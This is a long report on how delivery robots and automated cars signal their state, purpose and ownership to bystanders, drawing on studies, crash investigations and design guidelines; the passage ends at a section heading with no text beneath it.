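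People looked through the lenses in 27 of the 29 episodes, and in the other two they guessed what was wrong and cleared the path. Groups often laughed when they read that a puddle had stopped the robot. Most helpers checked the ground ahead and then said something like "Yeah, just keep going". Two people pushed the robot forward. Many stayed to see whether it would respond, and some cheered when it moved.

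The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help. Some mistook the waving flag for a greeting or the beep for a warning not to bump into the robot. Another nine understood that the robot needed help but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified. The other three were in a hurry. A plain sign saying that the robot was stuck and that anyone could help would have addressed most of these doubts, but the designers put that information behind lenses that only curious people looked into.

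Yu and colleagues argue that hiding it had an advantage. They report that only two of the 29 people who looked in left without helping. In an earlier experiment, a robot asked about 100 people for directions aloud, and only 36 completed the exchange. This comparison is weak because the 29 were by definition episodes in which people helped, so they cannot show how many looked and left. People who bend down to look into a robot are also more interested than the average person whom a robot stops.

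The 24 helpers who gave interviews were mostly pleased. Ten said they trusted the robot more afterwards, six said its uncertainty made little difference, and one trusted it less. Some thought the robot was intelligent to recognise its limits, and others were relieved that robots still needed people. A hidden researcher was driving the robot, but five helpers believed it was learning from the public's answers, so part of the extra trust came from a false idea of how it worked.

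### "Let me pass by"

Commercial robots tend to ask more directly. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin spent two weeks walking beside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. When a person blocked the way, the robots sounded a car-like horn or played the words of the title in a polite female voice. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid them.

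The robots drove silently round other obstacles, such as dogs, signs, boxes and other robots. One honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but quietly detoured round a barking dog. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a fuller account of the same fieldwork, calls the result "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots.

People interpreted this differently depending on what they were doing. One shop owner remembered being honked at while standing in front of a robot, and concluded that "it had to get to its place". Office workers on their way to lunch complained that the robots were in the way, while some patted the robots on the way back. People who worked on the street had learned the robots' routines. One delivery driver moved a cart aside at lunchtime because two robots usually came by together. Passers-by called the robots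 cute, but street workers preferred *giteukhada*, a Korean word meaning roughly "admirable" that older people often use to praise a child who has run an errand.

Cheon and Shin quote few comments on the spoken request itself, so the main evidence is that people obeyed it. They may have done so without thinking it fair, since stepping aside is often quicker than working out what a robot will do. The message gives the robot's purpose but no reason why the pedestrian should be the one to move. A robot that can drive round a dog can often drive round a person too. If the pavement is too narrow, the robot could say so, but it should still be ready to back up for someone who cannot step aside.

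### What to say about a failure

People want an explanation mainly when a machine surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot that did something odd, such as opening the dishwasher before fetching the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Participants rated a short statement of the circumstances behind the action 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, and a statement of the action alone 1.53. A message such as "waiting" on a robot that is obviously waiting would probably be no more useful.

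People who arrive after a robot has stopped also need to know what it was doing before. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot that failed to hand over a cup. They wanted an explanation in every version, and when the robot had not moved at all, they asked what it had been doing before. Someone who comes across a stationary robot on a pavement is in a similar position.

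The most useful experiment on wording is *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), in which 186 people watched videos of a robot that failed to put a screw into a tray of parts. The robot either said only that it could not complete its task, named the step that had failed, or gave the underlying reason. Participants then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

| What had gone wrong | Correct after a bare statement | Correct after the failed step | Correct after the underlying reason |
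|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Naming the failed step could mislead people. When the bin was empty, the robot said that it could not pick up a screw because it was unable to detect one, and 52 per cent of participants concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect. Only 5 per cent thought so when the robot said just that it could not pick up a screw. Someone who believed there were screws in the bin would check the camera instead of refilling it. Similarly, "Path not detected" on a delivery robot could lead people to suspect a faulty sensor when a bicycle is lying across the pavement.

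The robot that gave the underlying reason also spoke sooner, before attempting a step that was bound to fail, so LeMasurier and colleagues cannot separate the effects of wording and timing. An earlier experiment suggests that the wording matters. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 non-experts a simulated kitchen robot that got stuck. Participants diagnosed the fault better when the explanation included its cause, such as an object being hidden from view. Mentioning the last step the robot had completed also helped. The evidence that explanations helped people choose the right remedy was weaker, and each group had only 13 to 15 participants.

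Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write such explanations, and in a new setting it was right about 82 per cent of the time. That accuracy is low for a sign that strangers might act on, which is a good reason to use a fixed template instead and fill in a cause that the software has checked against its own decision.

Apologies seem to matter less than completing the task. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressions after an error only partly restored confidence in its abilities. The share of people willing to try it again fell from 90 per cent after one failure to 63 per cent after two. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people bet money on a robot and found that later successes restored its perceived reliability without any apology.

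Explanations can help trust recover over time. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help at once. Trust fell about as far whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better when it did. A passer-by who meets a robot only once has no later interactions in which to regain trust, so a sign on a pavement should use its few words for the cause and a contact, and leave out the apology.

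### Asking strangers for free help

Strangers who read why a robot is blocked also learn how to clear its way, so one objection is that the company is using the public as unpaid staff. In the Seoul fieldwork, people helped the robots without being asked. Street workers cleared paths and secured loose objects so that the robots could get by. A shopkeeper said that when a parked bicycle blocked a robot, the robot waited until someone moved the bicycle. The robots also had paid attendants, who followed in casual clothes and kept out of customers' sight.

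Helping a robot can also come to be seen as a duty rather than a favour. In an interview with Temple University (2026), Lindsay Ouellette, who studies robot abuse, counts not helping a stuck robot as abuse, alongside kicking and graffiti. This wrongly places the obligation on bystanders, who have agreed to nothing and do a company's broken machine no harm by walking past it.

Yu and colleagues recognise the risk of exploiting free labour, but weigh it against the pleasure and trust that their helpers reported. Those helpers were mostly students who had chosen to approach a novelty, so their answers are weak evidence of how a courier who has to move the same robot every week would feel. Even when people enjoy helping, that doesn't settle whether a company should depend on them. If each of Serve's 2,000 robots needed one 30-second favour a day, the public would be giving the company nearly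 17 hours of work daily.

Robots should still be allowed to ask for help, because otherwise one might block a wheelchair user for ten minutes when someone nearby could have freed it in five seconds. Making help optional would be fairer than banning requests. If nobody helps, the company should still clear the pavement within the time it has stated. It should also record each time someone helps, so that it can fix places where the robot repeatedly gets stuck.

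Researchers disagree about how a robot should ask for help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), an earlier study by Yu's group, found that people thought spoken requests impolite and proposed playful ones instead. Boos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion in their title, *Polite and Unambiguous Requests Facilitate Willingness to Help an Autonomous Delivery Robot*. The Sydney interviews support unambiguous requests, since nine of the 21 people who walked on had not known that the robot needed anything. A visible written request is clear without interrupting anyone. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) notes that robots mostly ask bystanders for help aloud. Speech is still necessary for people who cannot see a written request.

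### A template for a stop message

A good stop message states the machine's state, the cause of the stop, how long it will last, what a bystander may do, and whom to call. None of these studies tested all five parts together on a street. The failure experiments support stating the cause, and the Sydney interviews support stating what people may do. The other three parts follow from what someone stuck behind a robot needs to know.

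Suppose a delivery robot has stopped because a fallen hire bicycle lies across the pavement. The software has confirmed that the robot would continue if the bicycle were not there. It alerted an operator at 14:02, and the company can reliably send someone within eight minutes.

| Part | Rule | Wording on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Say what the machine is doing now | Stopped |
| Cause | Name the obstacle, not the failed step | Bicycle across the path |
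| Duration | Give a clock time that the company can meet | Moving again by 14:10 |
| What a bystander may do | Offer only safe, quick actions, and make them optional | No need to help, but you may move the bicycle |
| Whom to call | Give a number that reaches someone who can move the robot | Robot in your way? Call 555 0142, robot 27 |

The whole message is 28 words and takes about 14 seconds to read at two words a second. The state and cause take two and a half seconds, so they should be in large letters that people can read while walking past. The rest can be smaller. The robot should also play a short version aloud when someone comes close, because a blind person needs to know there is an obstacle ahead.

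A clock time is better than a duration such as "eight minutes" because it stays correct while the robot waits. If the company has no reliable estimate, the robot can show "Operator alerted at 14:02" instead. The operator should replace an estimated time before it passes.

If the cause is uncertain, the message should make that clear. "Cannot tell whether this puddle is safe" lets a passer-by correct the robot, while "obstacle ahead" would make them look for an obstacle that isn't there. At a police cordon, the fourth part of the message has to tell people what to leave alone. A robot should never invite anyone to lift a barrier or push the robot into the road, and its operator should not treat a stranger's wave as permission to continue.

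When an automated car stops across a junction, drivers and pedestrians on several sides first need to know whether it will stay there, since a stuck car looks the same as one giving way. It could show "NOT MOVING" on every side, but only if the system prevents it from pulling away until staff release it. Smaller text below can give the cause, the expected delay and a telephone number for people who are held up. The car should not display instructions to drive or walk round it, because it cannot guarantee what other traffic will do. Before it sets off again, it should change the message to "ABOUT TO MOVE" and wait until everyone in front of it is clear.

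## Showing who runs the machine and accounting for its conduct

A person can watch a delivery robot for ten minutes without finding out who owns it, what it is carrying, whether its cameras are recording or whether somebody is steering it. None of this shows in how the robot moves, so earlier braking or a clearer light would not help.

Cameras are especially hard for bystanders to judge by looking at them. Coco Robotics runs roughly 1,000 delivery robots and stores the data they collect about obstacles so that other robots can use it on their routes. According to Fortune (2026), the company now also passes this data to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. This may well benefit blind pedestrians, but bystanders couldn't tell from seeing a robot's camera that a second organisation receives its data.

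### Eight guidelines from Delft

*FIT Guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), short for "Function & Identity Transparency", sets out eight ways for a robot to show bystanders its owner and purpose. Guidelines 1 to 4 cover ownership, and 5 to 8 cover purpose. The booklet is part of a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology and draws on interviews and on co-creation sessions, in which participants develop design ideas with the researcher.

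| Guideline | What to show | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show ownership | A company name, legible from several angles | Covering the robot in branding |
| 2. Establish accountability | A contact who can control the robot | Promising help at hours when nobody answers |
| 3. Make human involvement visible | Working hatches, charging ports, inspection points | Decorative parts that suggest human work |
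| 4. Signal regulation | A licence plate, registration mark or certificate | A mark that implies more approval than the robot has |
| 5. Make status clear | Whether it is moving, turning or waiting | Constant flashing and scrolling text |
| 6. Help people anticipate it | Its route or area, and how long it will stay | A customer's home address |
| 7. Give cues about purpose | Shape, icons and short labels | Details of what somebody ordered |
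| 8. Justify the purpose | Its benefit to people who share the space | Exaggerated claims of public service |

Høystad compares the duty to name a machine's owner to the practice of putting a company name and phone number on scaffolding over a pavement, so that neighbours know whom to call. A logo is not enough, because people can't look up a symbol they don't recognise.

The booklet is inconsistent about support hours. Guideline 2 lets a company advertise limited hours, but the checklist at the end requires support whenever the robot is in a public space. The checklist's rule is better, because a robot blocking a ramp is just as much of an obstacle after the office has closed.

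Høystad tested the guidelines by showing 62 people AI-generated images of robots that did or did not follow them. Participants found the robots that followed the guidelines significantly more acceptable, and the cues made the robots' purpose and ownership clearer. But participants judged only pictures and did not have to get a real robot moved. The study also tested the eight guidelines as a set, so it cannot show which of them matter.

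Increasing acceptance may be the wrong goal for some of these cues. A charging port shows that someone visits the robot from time to time, but not that anyone is watching it now. Høystad warns against fake hatches and misleading certificates, but even real hatches and accurate certificates could make people feel safer than they have reason to.

### The people behind an "autonomous" robot

During more than 120 hours of fieldwork in Seoul, Cheon and Shin also interviewed people at 15 participating businesses and the casually dressed attendants who followed the delivery robots. Each morning the attendants drove the robots manually to their waiting places. During deliveries they adjusted speed and route with a controller when necessary, and came into view only if a customer had trouble collecting an order. Shop staff loaded the food and split large orders between several robots. But large signs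 at the docking stations read "autonomous driving". Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy", a show of self-sufficiency that depends on hidden work.

The sign matters to a bystander because it suggests there is nobody to talk to. But in Seoul, the person who could stop the robot was often a short distance behind it. A building manager who saw the robots every day had learned that a young man following one meant it was being tested, but a visitor could not have known this.

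Waymo can reasonably defend using the word for its own cars, because its remote staff give advice only when the driving system sends a request. The system is still driving the car, just as a taxi driver who phones a dispatcher for advice is still driving the taxi.

Advice from a remote worker can decide what an automated car does. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them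 before the Waymo car did.

Parents at the roadside in Austin would have seen a Waymo car wait correctly and then break the law for no visible reason. It probably did so because a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, gave it a wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey uses this case to question Waymo's staffing, and separately criticises the company for employing people abroad who need only a local driving licence. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). However, overseas staffing cannot explain the Austin mistake, because this worker was in Michigan.

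"Autonomous" is therefore accurate for a car that chooses its own path and sometimes requests advice. The word is misleading when somebody is steering the machine, or when it implies that no staff are involved. Cheon and Shin suggest that robots display their mode of operation, for example "remote assistance active". That label doesn't show whether a person is advising or driving, so "person steering remotely" would be clearer when it is true. A display like this would have shown bystanders in Los Angeles who had decided to drive under the police tape.

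### Names, codes and radio broadcasts

To complain about a robot, a bystander has to identify both the company and the particular machine. A fleet number identifies the machine and is easy to photograph or remember, but it needs to be legible as the robot leaves. A robot moving at 1.4 metres a second is 10 metres away after about seven seconds. By the rule for words on a car, the digits should be about 6 centimetres tall to be legible at that distance.

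| Method | What a bystander can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company name and fleet number | Who runs the machine and which one it is | How to reach anyone |
| Phone line | Why it is there and when it will move, if the person answering knows | Everything, if nobody answers |
| Scannable code | The operator, purpose, permits and data policy | What the machine is doing now, unless the page is live |
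| Camera notice | Whether it records, who keeps the video and how to ask about it | What the cameras recorded of them |
| Licence plate | A number that the authorities can trace | Usually the owner's name |
| Drone broadcast | The drone's identity number and position, and where its operator is or where it took off | The operator's name, the purpose and whether a camera is on |

A phone line is the only one of these methods that can get a blocked ramp cleared, and only if the person who answers can move the robot. It should also accept text messages so that deaf people can use it.

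A scannable code can lead to far more information, in several languages, but people have to get close to it. As a rule of thumb, a phone can scan a code from about ten times the code's width, so a 5-centimetre code works from about half a metre. That suits a parked robot, but people would have to walk alongside a moving one and bend down to scan it, and a blind person might never find the code.

A notice such as "Recording for navigation, video kept 7 days," followed by the company's name and a contact, would answer the questions people asked about the robotic bins in Manhattan, if the company does what the notice says. A camera symbol would not have answered them, because it shows only that there is a camera.

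Aviation authorities rely on radio to identify drones in flight because printed letters would have to be at least 17 centimetres tall to be readable at 60 metres, which is too big for many drones. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule, most drones that require registration must broadcast an identity number along with their position, height and speed. They also broadcast the location of the control station or, with some add-on transmitters, the take-off point. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so people nearby can receive it with a suitable phone and app.

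The agency keeps the name that goes with the number and can share it with the police. A resident might therefore learn that the drone over their garden took off from the car park next door, but not who is flying it or whether it is filming. They could walk over and ask, though an angry stranger could use the same information to find the pilot. A delivery company could help residents find out much of what is missing by publishing its drones' identity numbers next to a phone number.

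### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024), the car's detection system did not register that she was underneath. The car then dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

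An accurate display of the car's plan would have read something like "pulling over". It would not have warned anyone of the danger, because the software had not detected it. Anyone who could see the woman had information the car lacked, and needed a way to keep the car stationary more than an explanation of its behavior.

Cruise then had to explain the collision to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. On its report form, the agency asks for a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) and the U.S. Attorney's Office describe what the agency received.

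| Date in 2023 | What Cruise provided | Did it include the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | Spoken summary in a video call | No |
| 3 October, same call | Video of the crash | Yes, but that part did not play |
| 3 October, later | Copy of the full video | Yes |
| 3 October, afternoon | First written report | No |
| 11 October | Ten-day report | No |
| 3 November | Updated report | Yes |

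Cruise's early public statements also left out the dragging and stressed that another vehicle had caused the collision, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). That was true of the first impact, but an account can be accurate in everything it mentions and still mislead by leaving out what happened next, which in this case was the Cruise car's own doing.

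The law firm Cruise hired to investigate did not conclude that the company had intentionally misled regulators. In presenting the firm's findings, Cruise said that staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. Connection problems probably interfered with the video in three meetings, and staff did not describe what was missing.

In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. It had also added missing details to four reports about other, low-speed crashes.

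The internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen that evening, according to Fortune (2024). A company that relies on remote staff should therefore save timestamped copies of the images and messages they receive as carefully as it saves the car's own data.

### Explaining a collision on the spot and to an investigator

A more recent collision shows how much an account can change with its audience. On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said publicly that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV.

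The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, draws on footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. The girl got out of the fifth car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at that speed.

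The two accounts are compatible. Waymo's explains why the car had so little time to react, while the NTSB's includes details that let investigators ask whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a queue of vehicles outside a school. NHTSA is examining the car's behaviour around schools and its response after the impact, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

People at the scene more urgently needed to know whether anyone had called for help and whether the car would move again. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

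| | On the spot | To an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The injured person, witnesses, emergency crews | Regulators, safety investigators, possibly a court |
| Content | Whether the machine will stay still, whether help is coming, whom to contact | Everything it detected, planned and did, and what remote staff told it |
| Evidence | The software's current state and what a remote worker can see | Stored data, video from several sources, witness statements |
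| Time | Seconds to minutes | Days for a first report, a year or more for a full one |
| Typical failure | The software has missed something that people can see | The company leaves out something it knows |

Investigations are slow even when they go well. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a preliminary NTSB report within 30 days and the final one after 12 to 24 months.

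If nobody explains a collision at the scene, people will supply their own reason. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a man on a mobility scooter who felt that a Serve robot had blocked him wherever he went. He said its movement "just seemed really intentional". Serve later explained that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in his path. The robot then sensed him close by and stopped completely, which the company calls its fail-safe state, and he ran into it as he accelerated.

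Serve admits a fault and its explanation is plausible, but the explanation is the company's account of its own data, and the man could not check it. No message on the robot could have explained this at the time, because the software was making the prediction that turned out to be wrong.

### What an injured bystander can obtain

The company holds the most detailed records, including video, sensor data and messages to remote staff. Regulators receive a summary of certain crashes. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) explains that NHTSA's reporting order covers automated cars and some cars with driver assistance. The order applies to motor vehicles, so a collision with a pavement robot will not normally produce such a report.

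The public version of a crash report can be hard to match to an event. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report on a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, in which another car hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo car. The report, which is Waymo's own account, gives the time to the minute but blanks out the day and the street names. For pavement robots, the public often has only news coverage and volunteer collections such as the AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users* page. Its entry on Serve's bus-shelter crash in Chicago relies on the company's explanation of the cause.

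Police do not always get the video either. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes cases in which other drivers hit Waymo cars and fled. After a 2023 crash in Chandler, Arizona, a passenger photographed the other car's number plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for its video but never received it, and the case went inactive. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order to release video, to protect privacy.

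That concern is legitimate, because the footage also shows people who had nothing to do with the crash. But a company that won't release footage at a police officer's request is unlikely to release it to an injured pedestrian who writes to ask for it. A company could reduce the conflict by preserving the full recording immediately and releasing a short clip with other people's faces blurred.

A lawsuit can get further because, in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents and recordings from the other. Some people hurt by robots are taking this route. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports on that case and on a New Jersey cyclist who planned to sue Uber and a robot maker. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and many end in a settlement before a court examines the evidence. The pedestrian in the Cruise case reached a multimillion-dollar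 settlement with General Motors, according to ArcaMax, but a payment does not by itself provide an explanation.

Rights to the data vary by country, but a few steps help almost anywhere. An injured person or a witness should photograph the machine and its number, note the time and place, and quickly ask the company in writing to keep its recordings. The company should reply with a case number and, once it has checked its data, a plain account of what the machine did before, during and after the collision. That account should state whether a remote worker was involved and what the company still doesn't know. Cruise had to send NHTSA an updated report after ten days, and an injured person could reasonably expect a first written account by then.

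## How signals mislead, and what to do about it

Some collisions that companies have to explain could begin with the signal itself. A pedestrian who steps out because a car's light band is pulsing depends on the light working, the car stopping, and their own reading of the pulse being correct.

### Trusting the display more than the car

Overtrust is relying on a machine or its signal more than its reliability warrants. People may underestimate how often it fails or how serious a failure would be.

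*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports an early experiment on misleading signals. Eighteen participants in virtual-reality headsets walked along a pavement until a waste container forced them towards the road. A car approached from 39 metres away at 30 km/h, normally showing a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not. Each participant did this 12 times. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong on the ninth trial, so the car either stopped while showing the hand or drove on while showing the walking figure.

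Everyone did what the display indicated when it was correct, and all nine participants who saw an incorrect display waited. Their ratings of safety and trust dropped sharply in that trial and recovered in the next. Across the experiment, participants rated their trust in the display at 4.29 out of 5 and their confidence in the car at 3.79, although the same software controls both. Seven of the nine who saw the fault later said the car had behaved as expected.

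Nobody stepped out, which is reassuring, but only four or five people saw a walking figure on a car that kept going. Participants also viewed the virtual street in a small room, and some were afraid of walking into a wall.

### A yielding signal on a car that keeps going

The light-strip test that De Winter and Dodou describe was larger and had a more worrying result. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested 60 people aged 18 to 35 in a room-sized simulator in Leeds, where they could walk freely. A car came round a corner at 48 km/h and either gave way or kept going. A white light band pulsed in three-quarters of the trials in which the car gave way and stayed dark in all other trials. Half the participants saw the band come on one second before the car began to brake, and the rest saw it come on one second after. The consent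 form told everyone that a lit band meant the car was yielding.

On the 37th trial, after 18 correct signals, the band came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car did not slow down. The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding. Among the remaining 53 people, 19 (36 per cent) were on the road when the car passed. This had happened in only four of the 636 earlier trials in which the band was dark and the car kept going.

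The car took 2.8 seconds to cover those 38 metres. Crossing the 4.2-metre lane at 1.2 metres a second takes 3.5 seconds, so even someone who set off the moment the band lit up could not have crossed in time. Some people noticed the car was not slowing and stepped back.

Holländer's result is consistent with this one. Even if 36 per cent of people step out, there is an 11 per cent chance that no one in a group of five will.

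The false signal came on again in the 50th and last trial. Five of the 25 people who were used to a late signal were on the road when the car passed, but none of the 28 who were used to an early one were. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that an early signal leaves time to check whether the car is braking, and that people had learned from the first failure to use that time. The finding is based on only five people, so the experiment needs repeating.

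On a real street, a lamp could come on because of a fault, or the software could change its plan after switching the lamp on. Kaleefathullah and colleagues stress a case in which the lamp works properly. The car signals because it is stopping for someone farther down the road, but a nearer pedestrian, whom it has not detected, sees the signal too. They recommend teaching people that a signal may be meant for somebody else, with automatic emergency braking as a backstop. Teaching might help residents who meet these cars every day, but it will not reach most visitors or young children.

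A more dependable remedy is for the car to stop whenever its yielding signal comes on, even by mistake, unless stopping would be dangerous. The car in Leeds could have stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian by braking at 2.6 m/s², which is within the range it used when it gave way normally. A real car would need a sensor that detects whether the lamp is lit, because the lamp may come on without a command from the driving software. This remedy does not protect an undetected pedestrian who is nearer to the car than the stopping point, so the car also has to approach slowly.

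Lamps should also turn off when they fail, because a false "go" can lead to people being injured, while a false "wait" delays them by a few seconds, as it did in Holländer's experiment.

### Trust after repeated failures

In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a signal fails several times. They showed 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77 videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h, with a cyan light added to its windscreen. A steady light meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would let the viewer cross. After 18 trials with correct signals, the participants saw 18 more, six of which had incorrect signals.

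| Average rating | Before the trials | After correct signals | After six wrong signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | not asked | 5.69 | 4.22 |

Although a third of the signals in the second block were wrong, trust fell only to the middle of the scale. Older participants trusted the signal more throughout (5.17 against 4.29), and their ratings of its usefulness fell less after the failures. This is a concern because older people often need longer to get out of the way. However, these are a small group's ratings of videos, and they do not show whether older participants would have stepped out more often.

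A company therefore can't count on the public to notice a faulty signal and stop relying on it. It should compare each signal with what the car did next and switch off the signals on any car where the two don't match.

### From wrong signals to people in the road

A simple calculation shows why a small error rate matters:

people who step out = wrong signals × share who act without checking the movement

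Suppose a yielding signal is wrong 10 times in 1,000, and 40 per cent of people act on it without checking whether the car is slowing. Then four people per 1,000 signals step out in front of a car that will not stop. Both rates are invented, though 40 per cent is close to the share in Leeds.

| Change | Wrong signals per 1,000 | Share who do not check | People who step out per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
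| None | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Half as many errors | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| More people check | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Both improvements | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Half as many errors, but fewer people check | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| All the errors happen in the dark | 10 | 60% | 6 |

Halving a signal's errors doesn't make people safer if the share of people who don't check doubles. Some people will probably stop checking, because people learn to rely on a signal that is usually right. In Leeds, participants set off earlier as they gained experience with the band. Darkness and rain can also worsen both problems at once, because they make it harder for the car to detect people and for people to see whether it is braking.

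The result also depends on what counts as a wrong signal. If a car signals correctly to one person and another person thinks the signal is for them, it is wrong for the second person. A company that counted only lamp and software faults might report that one signal in 1,000 was wrong, when ten in 1,000 were wrong for pedestrians.

A fleet that gave 50,000 yielding signals a day would put 200 people a day in front of cars that were not going to stop for them. Emergency braking would prevent many of these collisions. A car travelling at 48 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 19.5 metres to stop. If the false signal appears when the car is 38 metres away, a person who steps out one second later is 24.6 metres from the car, and it can stop in time. If they step out half a second later than that, the gap is only 18 metres, and the car will hit them unless they get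 clear.

### A true signal that people read too widely

A signal can be accurate about one car and still lead a pedestrian to think the whole road is safe. In the two-lane experiment by Ye and colleagues, an instruction on cars that were giving way in one lane often led people to pay too little attention to cars in the other. People who made this mistake because of a display in the far lane had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane. That link is partly due to how the researchers defined being misled, which was looking and waiting too little.

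People also had a smaller safety margin in the near lane with every arrangement of displays than with no displays. The table gives this margin as the average time between a person leaving the path of the near-lane cars and the next car reaching that point.

| Near-lane cars | Far-lane cars | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| No display | No display | 2.63 s |
| Description | No display | 1.68 s |
| Instruction | No display | 1.82 s |
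| Instruction | Instruction | 1.91 s |
| Description | Description | 1.61 s |
| Instruction | Description | 1.42 s |
| Description | Instruction | 1.21 s |

The margins were smallest when displays in one lane described the cars and displays in the other instructed the pedestrian. A person might see BRAKING on the near car and STOP on the far one, and have to work out that only the second is an instruction. People waited longer when both lanes had displays (13.4 to 15.0 seconds, compared with 11.7 seconds when neither did), but they still had less time to spare.

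Manufacturers could remove much of this conflict by agreeing on one form of message, as Holländer and colleagues recommend, citing the common design of stop signs. Agreeing on descriptions would not be enough, though, since the margin was only 1.61 seconds when both lanes used them. If a car detects another vehicle approaching in the next lane without slowing, it should therefore keep its display off and rely on its braking. It should not warn the pedestrian about the other vehicle unless it can do so reliably, because once cars give such warnings, people would treat the lack of one as a sign that the road is clear.

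### Friendly eyes and polite messages

Eyes on a robot or vehicle can seem to be looking at a pedestrian when they are only following a fixed animation or showing a coming turn. Suppose a delivery robot's eyes turn left before it turns left, towards where a child is standing. The child thinks the robot is looking at them and assumes it will wait, although its software has not detected anyone.

A human driver who looks at a pedestrian has usually begun to decide what to do, but eyes displayed on an automated car can correctly follow a pedestrian even when the software has not decided to give way.

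None of the malfunction experiments above used eyes, so we don't know how often people make this error. However, De Winter and Dodou cite three studies in which participants mistook light signals for sensors. Someone who makes that mistake could easily think that a pair of eyes can see.

Polite messages create a similar problem. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) describes a display that tells pedestrians "thank you" and "you're welcome", and presents such designs as a way to increase social acceptance. A car that thanks someone for waiting appears to have understood what they did. If a timer triggered the message, it has created unwarranted trust in the car.

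Designers can check for this by switching off pedestrian detection while the machine is parked and then walking past it. If the eyes still seem to follow them or the display still shows a thank-you message, they should remove the feature or connect it to the detection software. Eyes meant only to make a robot look friendly should stay closed or still while the robot is moving.

### Whether a marked car invites abuse

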